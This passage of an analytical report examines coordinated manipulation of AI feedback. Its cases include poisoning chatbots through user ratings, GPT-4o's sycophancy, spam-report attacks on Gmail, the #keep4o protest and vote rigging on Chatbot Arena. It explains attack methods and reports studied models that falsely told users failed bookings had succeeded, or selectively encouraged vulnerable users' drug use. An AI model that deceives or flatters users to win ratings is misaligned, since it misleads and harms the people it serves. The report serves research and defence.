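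Xu and colleagues found no significant gain from training the chatbot itself on raw ratings alone. The chatbot improved when they used a reward model to label the many messages that users had not rated. Human judges rated 94.4% of responses from the final system, BlenderBot 3x, as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. A reward model probably reduces the effect of isolated false ratings, but it can also spread a consistent pattern of them to unrated messages. The paper doesn't measure which effect would be larger in an organized attack.

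User-level filters work only if the developer can tell which ratings came from the same person. Google and Anthropic could run such a filter before they separate ratings from accounts, or keep an anonymous label for each rater. Neither company discloses whether it does.

### GPT-4o's flattery

The clearest documented case of ratings affecting a major commercial model did not involve a coordinated campaign. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a rollback to the previous version on Monday that took about 24 hours.

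OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." According to its longer post-mortem of May 2, the update added user ratings to the training signals and changed how ChatGPT used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

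Each of those ratings may have been honest. Someone who clicks thumbs-up on a compliment is reporting a real preference, and the harm appears only when training on many such clicks gives the model a general tendency to please.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the sycophancy. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI sided with the users. The user test had the same weakness as the training signal, because both depended partly on what users liked in the moment. A successful rating campaign could also benefit from this weakness if the people behind it were in the test group.

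OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat bad behavior as a reason to block a release even when users in a live test approve. These measures would help against a campaign that makes a model generally more flattering or hostile, but much less against one that changes the model's answer on a single obscure subject, unless somebody thought to test that subject.

The episode is limited evidence about manipulation. OpenAI did not report a version of the update trained without the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused. The bias also came from a preference shared by a very large number of users, and a few hundred organized people would have far less weight in the same pool. The episode does show that a consistent bias in ratings can get past a large company's checks.

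Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already produced more extreme behavior in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the booking tool failed when the chatbot tried to book a ticket. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk people out of the trip. In another, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement.

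Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of users who would reward such behavior to 2%. The chatbot learned to identify these users from details in their background and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed nothing unusual. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

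The experiment made vulnerable users easier to recognize than they would be in reality, because the researchers had a language model write background descriptions that implied gullibility. It still suggests how a small group's ratings could affect a model without shifting the average. If the group has recognizable traits or asks about distinctive things, the model may change how it treats people who resemble the group. An attacker targeting a particular community might gain a lot from this, though one trying to reach the general public would gain little.

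### Deliberate poisoning through ratings

Researchers poisoned preference data before anyone tested whether an ordinary user could do it. Hillel and colleagues review studies from 2023 and 2024 in which researchers changed a model's style or planted a phrase that triggers bad behavior. In the studies involving poisoned preference data, the attackers could typically control both the question and the answer in the training set, as a dishonest contractor might. An ordinary user can't control the answer, because the chatbot writes it.

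*LLM Hypnosis*, which first appeared in July 2025, simulates an attacker who is a single ordinary user. The attacker controls only the prompts and the ratings, and upvotes the false answer whenever it appears. To check that a much stronger model could also be led to produce such answers, Hillel and colleagues tested GPT-5, which did so in 43% of trials. They could not train GPT-5 on the resulting ratings.

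The researchers ran the training experiments on an open model, Zephyr-7B-beta, and repeated them on Qwen 2.5-7B as a check. The attacker usually supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples, and a public dataset stood in for other users' ratings. After training, the researchers tested the model without the attacker's prompts by having it choose between a true and a false statement and answer open questions.

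| Attacker's goal | Choosing between two answers | Answering freely |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | Rose from 5% to between 51% and 65% | No lasting effect |
| Fake financial news, such as a stock market crash | Rose from 34% to 80.7% | No lasting effect |
| Code that skips a security check | Rose to 53% | 60% of solutions |

The model's score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who looked only at routine benchmarks would have missed the attack.

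The last column matters most because people normally ask chatbots open questions. On those questions, the attempts to plant false facts mostly failed. The model reverted to its original answers, even with training sets of up to 5,000 examples and as many as 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time, which is a weak result for an attacker who supplies half the data. The high figures for false facts come from a test in which the model had to pick one of two statements. A model can favor the false statement in that test without ever producing it in an open answer to a user.

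The code result is more worrying. The insecure code turned off the check that a program is connected to the right website, which can let an eavesdropper intercept the data. Zephyr presumably already knew how to write the code both ways, so the ratings only had to make the insecure version more common. Hillel and colleagues likewise conclude that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to overwrite what it knows. If that holds for larger models, rating campaigns would be better at changing a model's tone, slant or habits than at inserting new facts.

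The researchers also tested whether adding ordinary ratings would weaken the attack. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still picked the fake news 73% of the time. The attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the total. According to the paper, this is probably because ordinary ratings mostly concern other subjects and so don't counteract the poisoned ones. The result supports the worry in the election example, where the group's clicks were about 1% of all ratings but most of the ratings on its topic. The test didn't cover the case where many honest people rate true answers to the same question, which would surely happen with a stock market crash but might not with an obscure local dispute.

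The training method made a large difference. The main results come from Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which learns from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. With direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of answers, the paper reports an effect of 11% when the model chose between statements about the invented animal and 5% when it answered freely. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to their main result, but the vulnerability appears to carry over in a much weaker form.

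The simulation differed from a commercial chatbot in several ways. The simulated developer relied on ratings alone and trained on all of them, without filtering or human review. OpenAI's scores for correctness and safety would presumably penalize a false claim or insecure code however many people liked it. A real attacker would have to send hundreds of similar prompts from accounts that a company can limit or ban. Commercial models are also far larger than Zephyr, and nobody has published a test of this attack on one. Hillel and colleagues, who told major providers about the attack, acknowledge that companies may have safeguards the researchers could not evaluate.

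People sometimes reward bad behavior in real chats. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a log in which a user gave positive feedback after getting a chatbot to break its rules. This is a single case, with no sign of coordination and no indication that any developer trained on it.

### Mistaken feedback and scarce lessons

More recently, Kongsilp (2026) studied feedback that misleads by accident. *Learning through Discernment* describes small models trained each night on the day's work, with simulated users who were sometimes polite about failures or unaware of them. The paper doesn't test malicious users or campaigns, and its feedback is conversational rather than a thumbs-up. It is still useful for understanding how much harm a few bad examples can do when a system has few examples to learn from.

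The models had 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, the smaller one shopped in a simulated online store, where it initially scored 13 out of 100. When it learned only from purchases that had actually gone well, it reached 62 within a week. In other runs, a separate model judged from the user's reaction whether the shopping model should learn from each attempt. The separate model sometimes mistook a warm "thank you for trying" for approval when the shopping model had bought nothing.

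Kongsilp ran 20 two-week trials with three versions of the reader. In seven of them, the shopping model learned from at least one failed attempt on the first night. In six of those seven, the model more or less stopped buying things and ended with a score between 0 and 3. In one of the other 13 trials, the model never learned anything and ended at 6. In the rest, it ended at 28 or higher. No model had more than six examples to learn from on its first night, so one bad example could be a large part of its training.

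A stricter reader, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, misclassified polite complaints and give-ups as success 1.0% of the time, down from 15.8%. But it also missed more real approval, which left the model with about two lessons a day. The four trials that survived the first night scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although almost all their lessons were correct. Kongsilp doesn't know why the scores fell. Developers who filter ratings to keep out a campaign may face a similar trade-off, since a strict filter also removes some honest feedback.

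In a customer-service simulation, customers couldn't see whether the agent had really changed their booking. They thanked it sincerely and the reader understood them correctly, but 80% of the conversations the reader accepted were failures. The developer would have had to check the bookings to find these failures, since there were no insincere users to look for.

These models are tiny and learn every night from a handful of examples, while a company like OpenAI pools ratings from a huge number of people and tests the updated model before release. The shopping model was also a personal assistant for one user, so a bad lesson would hurt only that user. A customer-service agent that learned this way would be more vulnerable to a campaign, because a few customers who praised its failures could change how it treated every later customer.

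## Documented campaigns through ratings, reports and suggested corrections

The best-documented campaign against a system that learns from its users' clicks targeted Gmail's spam filter. No comparable campaign has been documented for chatbot ratings. People have blamed organized groups for several other incidents, but the evidence of coordination, of an effect on the system, or of both is usually weak.

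### Spammers and Gmail's "not spam" reports

Gmail users can report that a message in their spam folder is not spam, and Google uses these reports to find its filter's mistakes. Spammers can open Gmail accounts and file false reports. Google's anti-abuse staff saw some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge quantities of spam as legitimate, and Google recorded at least four large attempts of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018 (Bursztein, 2018, *Attacks against machine learning*).

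A spam filter is a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to sort items into categories. If enough spam in the training data is labeled "legitimate," the next version of the filter lets similar messages through to everyone. Bursztein calls this model skewing. It meets all three conditions for coordinated manipulation, and the misstatement is unusually easy to establish because a spammer knows that his message is spam, whereas a chatbot user who clicks thumbs-up might like the answer.

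Google evidently received the false reports, since it could count the attempts, but Bursztein doesn't say whether they changed what the filter blocked. He recommends limiting how many examples one user can contribute, comparing each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and not launching one that fails a fixed set of test messages. He doesn't say which of these checks Google had in place that winter. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so spammers who skewed one of them would still have had to get past the rest.

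Spammers have an easier task than a group that wants to change a chatbot. They can make money from messages that get through, and they can check their progress by emailing themselves and seeing which folder the message lands in.

Bursztein also describes a 2017 campaign in which a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings to drag down the CNN app in Google's and Apple's app stores. He doesn't report how far the app fell or how either store responded. The case falls outside a definition limited to AI systems because the target was a news app. However, 4chan users had targeted Tay the year before, and they could evidently organize a ratings campaign too.

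### A mistranslation about Hong Kong

In June 2019, during a week of violent political clashes in Hong Kong, people noticed that Google Translate was translating "I am sad to see Hong Kong become part of China" into Chinese with "happy" in place of "sad." The error appeared in both simplified and traditional characters (Hong Kong Free Press, 2019). Reporters reproduced it on the morning of June 14 but got a correct translation an hour later (Taipei Times, 2019).

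Google Translate let users suggest better translations, so a group could in principle have planted the error. *Google Translate sabotage* (2019), a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, makes that accusation in its title but offers no evidence. Google didn't confirm it. Danny Sullivan, a Google official, said the company was looking into the cause, according to Al Arabiya's *Hong Kongers alarmed by Google translation gaffe* (2019). Google doesn't appear to have published a cause.

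An ordinary software error seems more likely than a coordinated campaign. The Taipei Times reported that sentences about some other combinations of countries or territories were mistranslated in the same way, and people campaigning about Hong Kong had no obvious reason to change those. Google said its translator uses patterns from millions of existing translations. "Happy to see" probably appears in them far more often than "sad to see," so the translator may have defaulted to the more common phrase.

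Taiwan News found similar reversals. Google Translate rendered "Down with the Communist Bandits" as "Living with Communist Bandits," and most of the more than 60 people who commented blamed the suggestion feature. But Google Translate also turned "Down with the 50-cent Party," a reference to paid pro-China trolls, into a phrase about a party with 50 cents. That looks like a software error in which "party" was translated as a celebration, since a propagandist would have had little reason to suggest it.

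People suspected China's supporters partly because the errors suited them. Bursztein warns against inferring responsibility from who benefits. He writes that Google had seen attackers boost other people's legitimate content, hoping the company would punish the owners.

### Jokes on Alexa

Amazon's Alexa Answers gave the public a much more direct way to change what a system told other people. When enough people asked the voice assistant Alexa a question it couldn't answer, Amazon posted the question on a website where anyone with an Amazon account could reply. When the service launched, a Fortune article (2019) cited the example of Tay and raised the possibility of smart speakers reading out conspiracy theories. Bill Barton, an Amazon vice president, said the company was relying on people's "positive energy and good faith."

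VentureBeat describes how Amazon chose among the replies. After reading one out, Alexa asked whether it had answered the question. The user's feedback raised or lowered the reply's score, and members of the site also gave star ratings. Alexa used high-scoring replies more often and didn't use those that scored too low. Members could also flag a reply for breaking the rules, which withdrew it until someone rewrote it. A group could therefore have written its own replies, voted them up and flagged competing ones.

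Within weeks of the launch of Alexa Answers, VentureBeat found that Alexa devices were giving joke, false and promotional answers. Alexa told people that the human body has 420 pressure points, and listed "my moms cooking" among the plants that are bad for cats. Users answered questions about zombies in Florida by advertising a local "zombie run." Amazon said it took quality seriously and would continue to develop the service, and some of the questions and answers later disappeared. When Amazon brought Alexa Answers to Germany, VentureBeat found that the vetting was still poor.

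The false replies reached the public, while Bursztein does not report a comparable effect for the Gmail attacks. But VentureBeat identified no group behind the replies. One person could have written the joke about 420, a number associated with cannabis, and there is no sign that pranksters voted together to keep it in circulation. This was trolling without a common aim, so it does not count as coordinated manipulation.

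### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The campaign to keep GPT-4o began in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5, and continued after the company restored GPT-4o days later. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Posting peaked in February 2026, around the time OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT.

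Protesters could give GPT-5's answers a thumbs-down or report bad answers on a public form, and OpenAI may use the form submissions for training and evaluation. Switching models also provided feedback. According to *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), the Chinese version of OpenAI's launch announcement, the company continually trains GPT-5's router, the component that selects a model for each request, on signals that include how users switch between models and how often they prefer a response.

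There is no public evidence that anyone organized mass thumbs-downs. Wu counted 6,262 posts about collective action, a category that covers petitions, calls to take part and discussions of strategy. The coding scheme has no separate category for ratings inside ChatGPT, so some of those posts could have urged people to click thumbs-down without the results showing it. On OpenAI's developer forum, a reply in the thread *Why is user feedback still handled through 90s-style forums* gives one user the ordinary advice to press the downvote button in ChatGPT and add comments.

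The documented tactics were public. *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, a petition, asked OpenAI to stop sending GPT-4o users' messages to GPT-5. According to Mashable (2026), a petition to keep the model had more than 13,600 signatures by early February 2026, and members of a Reddit forum said they were canceling their subscriptions en masse. In a press release that month, #keep4o (2026) demanded that OpenAI apologize, restore the old models, and publish their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others could run them. In March, #keep4o produced its *EU / EEA Consumer Complaint Guide* (2026), with email templates in German, English and French.

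The closest example to a coordinated downvoting campaign occurred on Reddit, where OpenAI staff had invited questions about GPT-5.1. Within hours, the post had more than 1,200 comments and 1,300 downvotes, according to The Decoder. OpenAI said that some staff replies may have been invisible because Reddit collapses heavily downvoted comments. The Decoder doesn't report that anyone organized the downvoting. Reddit votes change what readers of a thread see but have no direct effect on ChatGPT.

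The posts and petitions probably affected ChatGPT through decisions by OpenAI's staff. Willison recorded that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised to watch how much people used GPT-4o when he agreed to restore it in August 2025. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI later said it had used the feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A protest can therefore change a model for everyone even if the protest is not in any training data.

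The main difficulty is misstatement, and the answer differs from one tactic to the next:

| Tactic | Could it affect other users? | Does it misstate a judgment? | Evidence that protesters used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts and petitions | Yes, through staff decisions | No, if sincere | Documented |
| Canceling subscriptions | Possibly, through staff decisions | No | Users' own claims |
| Switching from GPT-5 to GPT-4o | Yes, through the router | No, if they preferred GPT-4o | Likely, but no public count |
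| Thumbs-down on GPT-5 answers they disliked | Yes, if OpenAI used the ratings | No | No sign of a campaign |
| Thumbs-down on every GPT-5 answer | Yes, if OpenAI used the ratings | Yes, for answers they found good | No sign of a campaign |

On this evidence, the campaign was an organized, sincere protest. About 40% of the posts that Wu could interpret gave a specific reason for keeping or valuing GPT-4o, most often trust in the model or an emotional bond with it. Lai found expressions of attachment in about 27% of posts from the first days. These explanations are some evidence of sincerity, although an organizer can also supply reasons for people to post.

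It's harder to know how many people took part. The accounts in Wu's collection averaged almost ten posts each, and neither Wu nor Lai checked whether every account belonged to a different person. Lai also kept posts from automated accounts. According to Wu, some participants objected to critics who dismissed them as fake accounts or spam. Someone who ran many accounts and posted sincerely from each would resemble the person who votes honestly from 500 accounts.

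When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it cited usage rather than the number of posts, saying that only 0.1% of its users still chose the model on a given day. Members of the Reddit forum disputed this figure. Protesters could have inflated it with extra accounts, but this would have been expensive because OpenAI had limited the restored model to paying users.

### Why the record on chatbot ratings is so thin

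No operator or news organization appears to have confirmed an organized campaign of false ratings against a commercial chatbot. Either such campaigns are rare, or companies know of them and don't disclose them.

One reason to expect few campaigns through ratings, reports and suggested corrections is that attackers can influence chatbots more easily by planting web content for them to use. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that companies selling peptides, which some people take to improve their bodies, spammed a Reddit forum to get into AI answers. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes a Washington Post investigation of the Ballot Brief, an election site that one man built with AI. In the newspaper's tests, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election, and Microsoft's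 Copilot cited it in 75%. Someone who plants a page can check whether it worked by asking the chatbot a question, which is much harder for someone who submits fake ratings.

The Post's reporters could measure the Ballot Brief's influence by asking chatbots questions and counting how often the answers cited it. They couldn't investigate a rating campaign this way, even a successful one, because chatbots don't cite the ratings that shaped an answer.

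OpenAI does disclose some coordinated abuse. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt by more than 15,000 accounts to distill ChatGPT, which means training another model on its answers. Weeks earlier, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it took down a malicious Russian plan to spread misinformation*, OpenAI had reported stopping an influence campaign it believed to be Russian. If OpenAI had found a rating campaign of similar size, it might well have announced that too.

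However, its silence is only weak evidence that no rating campaign took place. A company that reports distillation or propaganda can present itself as defending its product or the public. If it reported a rating campaign, it would tell customers that strangers had tried to change their chatbot, and show other attackers that it takes ratings seriously enough to be worth targeting. Bursztein advises companies to reveal as little as possible to people probing their systems. Google disclosed the attacks on Gmail but not how well they worked. A company may also miss a campaign on an obscure topic because it barely changes the overall totals.

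Large volunteer campaigns are probably rare, because organizers have to recruit people and usually do so where others can read the instructions. The #keep4o campaign had thousands of accounts, a strong grievance and an obvious button to press, yet there is no known call for mass thumbs-downs. This reasoning doesn't apply to one person who buys accounts on the active black markets Bursztein describes, because that person doesn't have to recruit anyone.

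Some useful evidence may already be public. Researchers could search #keep4o posts for instructions to rate GPT-5's answers down. Finding none would support the view that campaigns are rare, at least among groups that recruit openly. Black-market advertisements for chatbot ratings would be evidence against that view, especially if the sellers had repeat customers.

Companies' own records would be more informative. OpenAI could publish the daily number of thumbs-downs around August 7, 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, along with the number of accounts that sent them. A jump alone would be weak evidence of manipulation, because people who sincerely disliked GPT-5 would also cause one. Researchers would need to check whether particular accounts marked down nearly everything, including answers that neutral judges liked, and whether those accounts were new or acted at the same times.

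If a company reported that it had found no campaigns, outsiders would need to know how good it was at finding them. The company could measure this by having staff run fake campaigns without warning the team that looks for abuse. Suppose there were three real campaigns in a year and the team had the same independent chance of catching each one. If that chance were 90%, the team would have a 0.1% chance of missing all three. If it were 10%, the chance of missing all three would be 73%, so a report of no campaigns would be weak evidence that there were none.

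## How votes become a leaderboard and how far one vote reaches

Companies keep the later stages of rating-based training private, so nobody outside can calculate the effect of one thumbs-down. Votes on Arena are easier to study because Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its votes. Anyone can rerun the calculation with a few votes added, removed or reversed.

### From a prompt to a ranking

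Visitors to Arena compare two unnamed models in Battle Mode and get a new pair after each vote (Arena, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, 2026). *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the site, describes two buttons besides those for picking a winner, "tie" and "both are bad," and visitors who can't decide may keep chatting until they can. The site asks for comparisons because it is hard to get many strangers to apply one grading scale. Arena lists a model once its score has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more.

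In January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on some 50 models. On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) reported 9,241,799 votes and 427 models on its text leaderboard. Some of the newer votes come from people who hadn't set out to compare anything. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in March 2026 the site began turning 10% of direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one model, into battles between two random models, and it has counted those votes since May. These voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier answers in the chat, so Arena corrects for both when it calculates scores.

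The leading models' scores are close together. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, and the third and fourth models both had 1,512. The models in fifth to tenth place were within 6 points of one another. In the category for software and IT services, which had about 3.1 million votes, the top model led by a single point (Arena, 2026).

### What a score means

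The scores are Bradley-Terry scores, and they translate directly into predictions about battles. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, give the formula on the scale that Arena uses:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

Two models with equal scores should each win half of the battles between them. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points, so it should win about 51% of their battles. It should win about 78% of battles against Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points. These predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every model would not change them. Chatbot Arena therefore fixed the scale by assigning one older model a score of 1,114.

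Arena's software calculates the scores from the complete record of who beat whom. For any set of scores, the formula gives a probability for each recorded result, and the software adjusts the scores until the whole record is as probable as possible. Each model's predicted number of wins then matches its actual number, leaving aside Arena's weights and corrections. Chatbot Arena counted a tie as half a win for each side.

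A vote therefore has more effect when the result is unexpected. If Gemini 4 Carbon beats Granite, the formula had already predicted 0.78 of a win, so the vote adds only 0.22. If it loses, the vote takes away 0.78.

Chatbot Arena originally used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' scores after each game. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley-Terry scores because these are better statistical estimates. As a side effect, an old vote counts as much as a new one. A false vote becomes a smaller share of the record as more votes arrive, but it stays there until Arena finds and removes it.

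Since July 2025, Arena has weighted battles in inverse proportion to how often each pairing appears, so that new and retired models with few battles are treated fairly. A false vote on a rare pairing therefore presumably has more effect than one on a common pairing, although a manipulator will rarely be offered a rare one.

### How many votes reverse an order

Suppose there are only two models, A and B, nobody votes for a tie, and A has won 5,050 of their 10,000 battles. The formula gives A a lead of about 3.5 points. B has 4,950 wins, so 101 more votes would put it ahead by 5,051 to 5,050. If A had won 5,200 battles, its lead would be about 14 points and B would need 401 more votes.

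The manipulator has to make up the difference in wins and add one vote. That difference depends on the gap in scores and on how many battles the two models have had. If A had won 50,500 of 100,000 battles, it would still lead by 3.5 points, but B would need 1,001 votes. The site's total number of votes hardly matters. Nine million votes, mostly on other models, don't protect a model that leads by a few points after a few thousand battles of its own.

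New models' scores are therefore the easiest to move. If a model has just reached Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes and has won half its battles against opponents of equal strength, about 21 extra wins would raise its score by 7 points, the gap between first and second place in November. After 50,000 such battles, the same rise would take about 1,030 extra wins. These are rough estimates because they treat the opponents' scores as fixed and ignore Arena's weights.

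### Votes that move a bystander

A vote can also change the rank of a model that wasn't in the battle. When model A loses a battle, its score falls, and a third model ranked just below A can move above it.

The bystander's own score can change too, because the software fits all the scores together. Min and colleagues base a rigging strategy on this. Suppose the first example includes a third model, C, which has fought only B and has won 5,025 of 10,000 battles. This puts C about 1.7 points above B. A is 3.5 points above B, so C is in second place even though it has never met A. Now 50 people vote for B over A. B gains on A, and C gains with it because C's record against B hasn't changed. A's lead over B is now slightly smaller than C's, so C takes first place without anyone casting a new vote on it.

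Arena has to rank many models through shared opponents in this way. With 427 models there are 90,951 possible pairs, so 9.2 million votes would give each pair about 100 battles if Arena spread them evenly. But Arena shows new and leading models more often and has retired many old ones, so many pairs have probably had few battles or none.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes someone would have to delete from a leaderboard's data to change which model ranks first. Testing every set of votes would take far too long, so their method takes two closely ranked models and uses an approximation from calculus to estimate how much removing each vote would narrow the gap between them. It then deletes the votes with the largest estimated effect and refits all the scores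 exactly. A flip in the order confirms that deleting those votes is enough, but if there is no flip, a damaging set may still exist, because votes with little individual effect can have a large combined effect.

In a public dataset of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, deleting two votes, or about 0.003%, changed which model ranked first. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4, and each deleted vote recorded a loss by one of them to a much weaker model. Upsets like these have the most effect on a score. The voters had asked about packaging Python code and about C++ projects for a student's CV. GPT-5.1, which the researchers used as a judge, preferred the GPT-4 answer both times. Deleting three votes changed which models made the top five, and deleting one changed the top ten.

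Every vote the researchers deleted to change the Chatbot Arena ranking came from a battle involving at least one of the models that swapped places. They looked for swaps caused entirely by deleting votes from other models' battles and found none. Votes in those battles can still influence a model indirectly, but in this test the votes in its own battles mattered more.

The number of votes that must be deleted to change first place depends heavily on how close the leaders are. It was 38 when Huang and colleagues removed every battle involving the second-place model, and 63 when they removed the models in second to fifth place.

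MT-bench's ranking was much harder to change. It has 80 questions designed to separate strong models from weak ones, and most of the people who judged the answers were graduate students. Changing which model ranked first required deleting 92 of 3,355 judgments, or 2.74%. The researchers suggest that the expert judges and careful questions explain the difference. But when a language model did the judging, MT-bench still required deleting 1.67% of the judgments, compared with 0.018% on Chatbot Arena. The questions may therefore matter more than the judges, or the six models on MT-bench may simply have been further apart. A manipulator's effort also depends on the number of votes rather than the percentage, and 92 is not many.

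### Why fragility is not evidence of rigging

The method searches a finished dataset for the votes that most affect the ranking, and any close contest contains some. When Huang and colleagues applied it to historical NBA results, deleting 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. This doesn't suggest that anyone fixed those games, and the two votes against GPT-4 may not have been manipulation either. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that users may have misclicked or not paid attention. They may also have liked the weaker model's answer.

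Removing votes at random has far less effect. When a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, were deleted in each of 100 trials, the top model stayed first in 77 of them. On every other dataset, the top model stayed first in all 100.

Outsiders can add votes to Arena but can't delete them as the researchers did. With only two models, the number of votes needed is the same, since adding 101 wins for B reverses the order just as deleting 101 of A's wins does. On a full leaderboard, a manipulator has to wait until the site offers a useful pairing and then work out which models are in it. The 0.003% figure also doesn't apply to today's nine million votes, because the gaps between models and the number of battles behind each score are different.

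### What ties do to the alarm

A lead as small as 3.5 points may be luck. If A and B were equally good, one of them would still lead by 100 wins or more in about a third of all runs of 10,000 battles. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead is 3.5 points plus or minus about 7, which includes zero. The 14-point lead has the same margin of error, so it is very unlikely to be luck.

Arena now publishes two kinds of rank. The raw rank orders the models by score. The rank spread shows the best and worst places a model could hold given all the models' confidence intervals, and two models count as tied if their spreads overlap. The spreads can be wide. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's ranking code, lists scores for the top ten models in a sample of released votes. OpenAI's o3 is fourth with 1,079 points and a confidence interval of 1,073 to 1,086. By Arena's rule, it could place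 from second to ninth among those ten.

Huang and colleagues repeated their test with ranks based on confidence intervals, in which several models can share first place. They counted any model joining or leaving the group in first place as a change.

| Dataset | Votes deleted to change the top score | Votes deleted to change the group in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
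| Vision Arena, for questions about images | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| WebDev Arena, for building web pages | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.52%) |
| Search Arena, for models that search the web | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
| MT-bench | 92 (2.74%) | 92 (2.74%) |

Allowing ties made most of the crowdsourced rankings harder to change. It also makes the two-vote result much less alarming, because two models that swap places when two votes are removed were never clearly first and second. But 29 votes out of 57,477 is still very few. Search Arena's ranking became easier to change, probably because a model can join a tie for first place without overtaking the leader.

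Confidence intervals offer much less protection against a campaign. They measure chance variation, assuming that votes are independent draws from the same population, which coordinated votes are not. In the second example, A's 14-point lead was well outside the margin of error, but 401 votes for B would still erase it. Extra votes also tend to narrow the interval, so a successful campaign can make a false score look more precise.

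Readers may not look at the spread anyway. Arena gives every model a raw rank, without ties, and on its November page it introduces the leader by its 7-point margin over second place. Someone who wants to advertise a model as number one only has to change the raw rank, even if the model's spread runs from first to fifth.

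## Simulated vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

Arena picks the two models in each battle and hides their names, so anyone who wants to push a model up the ranking first has to recognize its answers. In December 2024 and January 2025, three research teams published simulations of this attack on Chatbot Arena, as Arena was then called. Their main estimates of the votes needed range from hundreds to a tenth of all votes. Most of the difference comes from what each team counted and which models it tried to move. All three teams used old votes, and none tried to change the live ranking.

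### A tenth of the votes

Zhao and colleagues imagined a dishonest developer promoting its own model. Such a developer can check how likely its model would have been to write a given answer. On real Arena answers, this check recognized 91% to 100% of those that the three test models had written, and correctly rejected 87% to 90% of the rest. The developer then votes for its model whenever it appears. The simulation used about 55,000 public votes on 64 models and gave the attacker a growing share of them:

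| Test model | Original rank | 1% false votes | 5% false votes | 10% false votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 23 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 36 | 32 | 28 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 34 | 34 | 29 |

At 10%, every model rose. The paper reports that each moved more than four places, but Llama-2-7b-chat rose exactly four. At 1%, the same model fell two places, although turning losses into wins can't lower a model's score. Changes of one or two places therefore probably reflect noise in the calculation more than the attack.

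Careless voters did not move the same models in a consistent direction. When 5% of the votes were random, one model rose one place and the other two fell two places each.

Rigging a tenth of the votes may not take an enormous campaign. The three models together took part in fewer than a tenth of the battles, or fewer than 2,000 each on average. An attacker who controlled a tenth of each model's battles would cast fewer than 200 false votes per model on average, but would also have to go through thousands of battles in which the model never appeared.

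Zhao and colleagues defend the 10% figure by noting that the site shows new models more often. In the 100 prompts they sent to the live site in October 2024, a fifth of the answers came from two versions of Yi-Lightning, which came out two days later. Each version produced about a tenth of the answers, so it appeared in roughly one battle in five. A developer whose model appeared that often could collect false votes quickly.

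However, the study is small. Its three targets are open models from the middle of the leaderboard, so it provides no estimate for the top places, where a higher rank brings the most publicity.

### Votes and interactions

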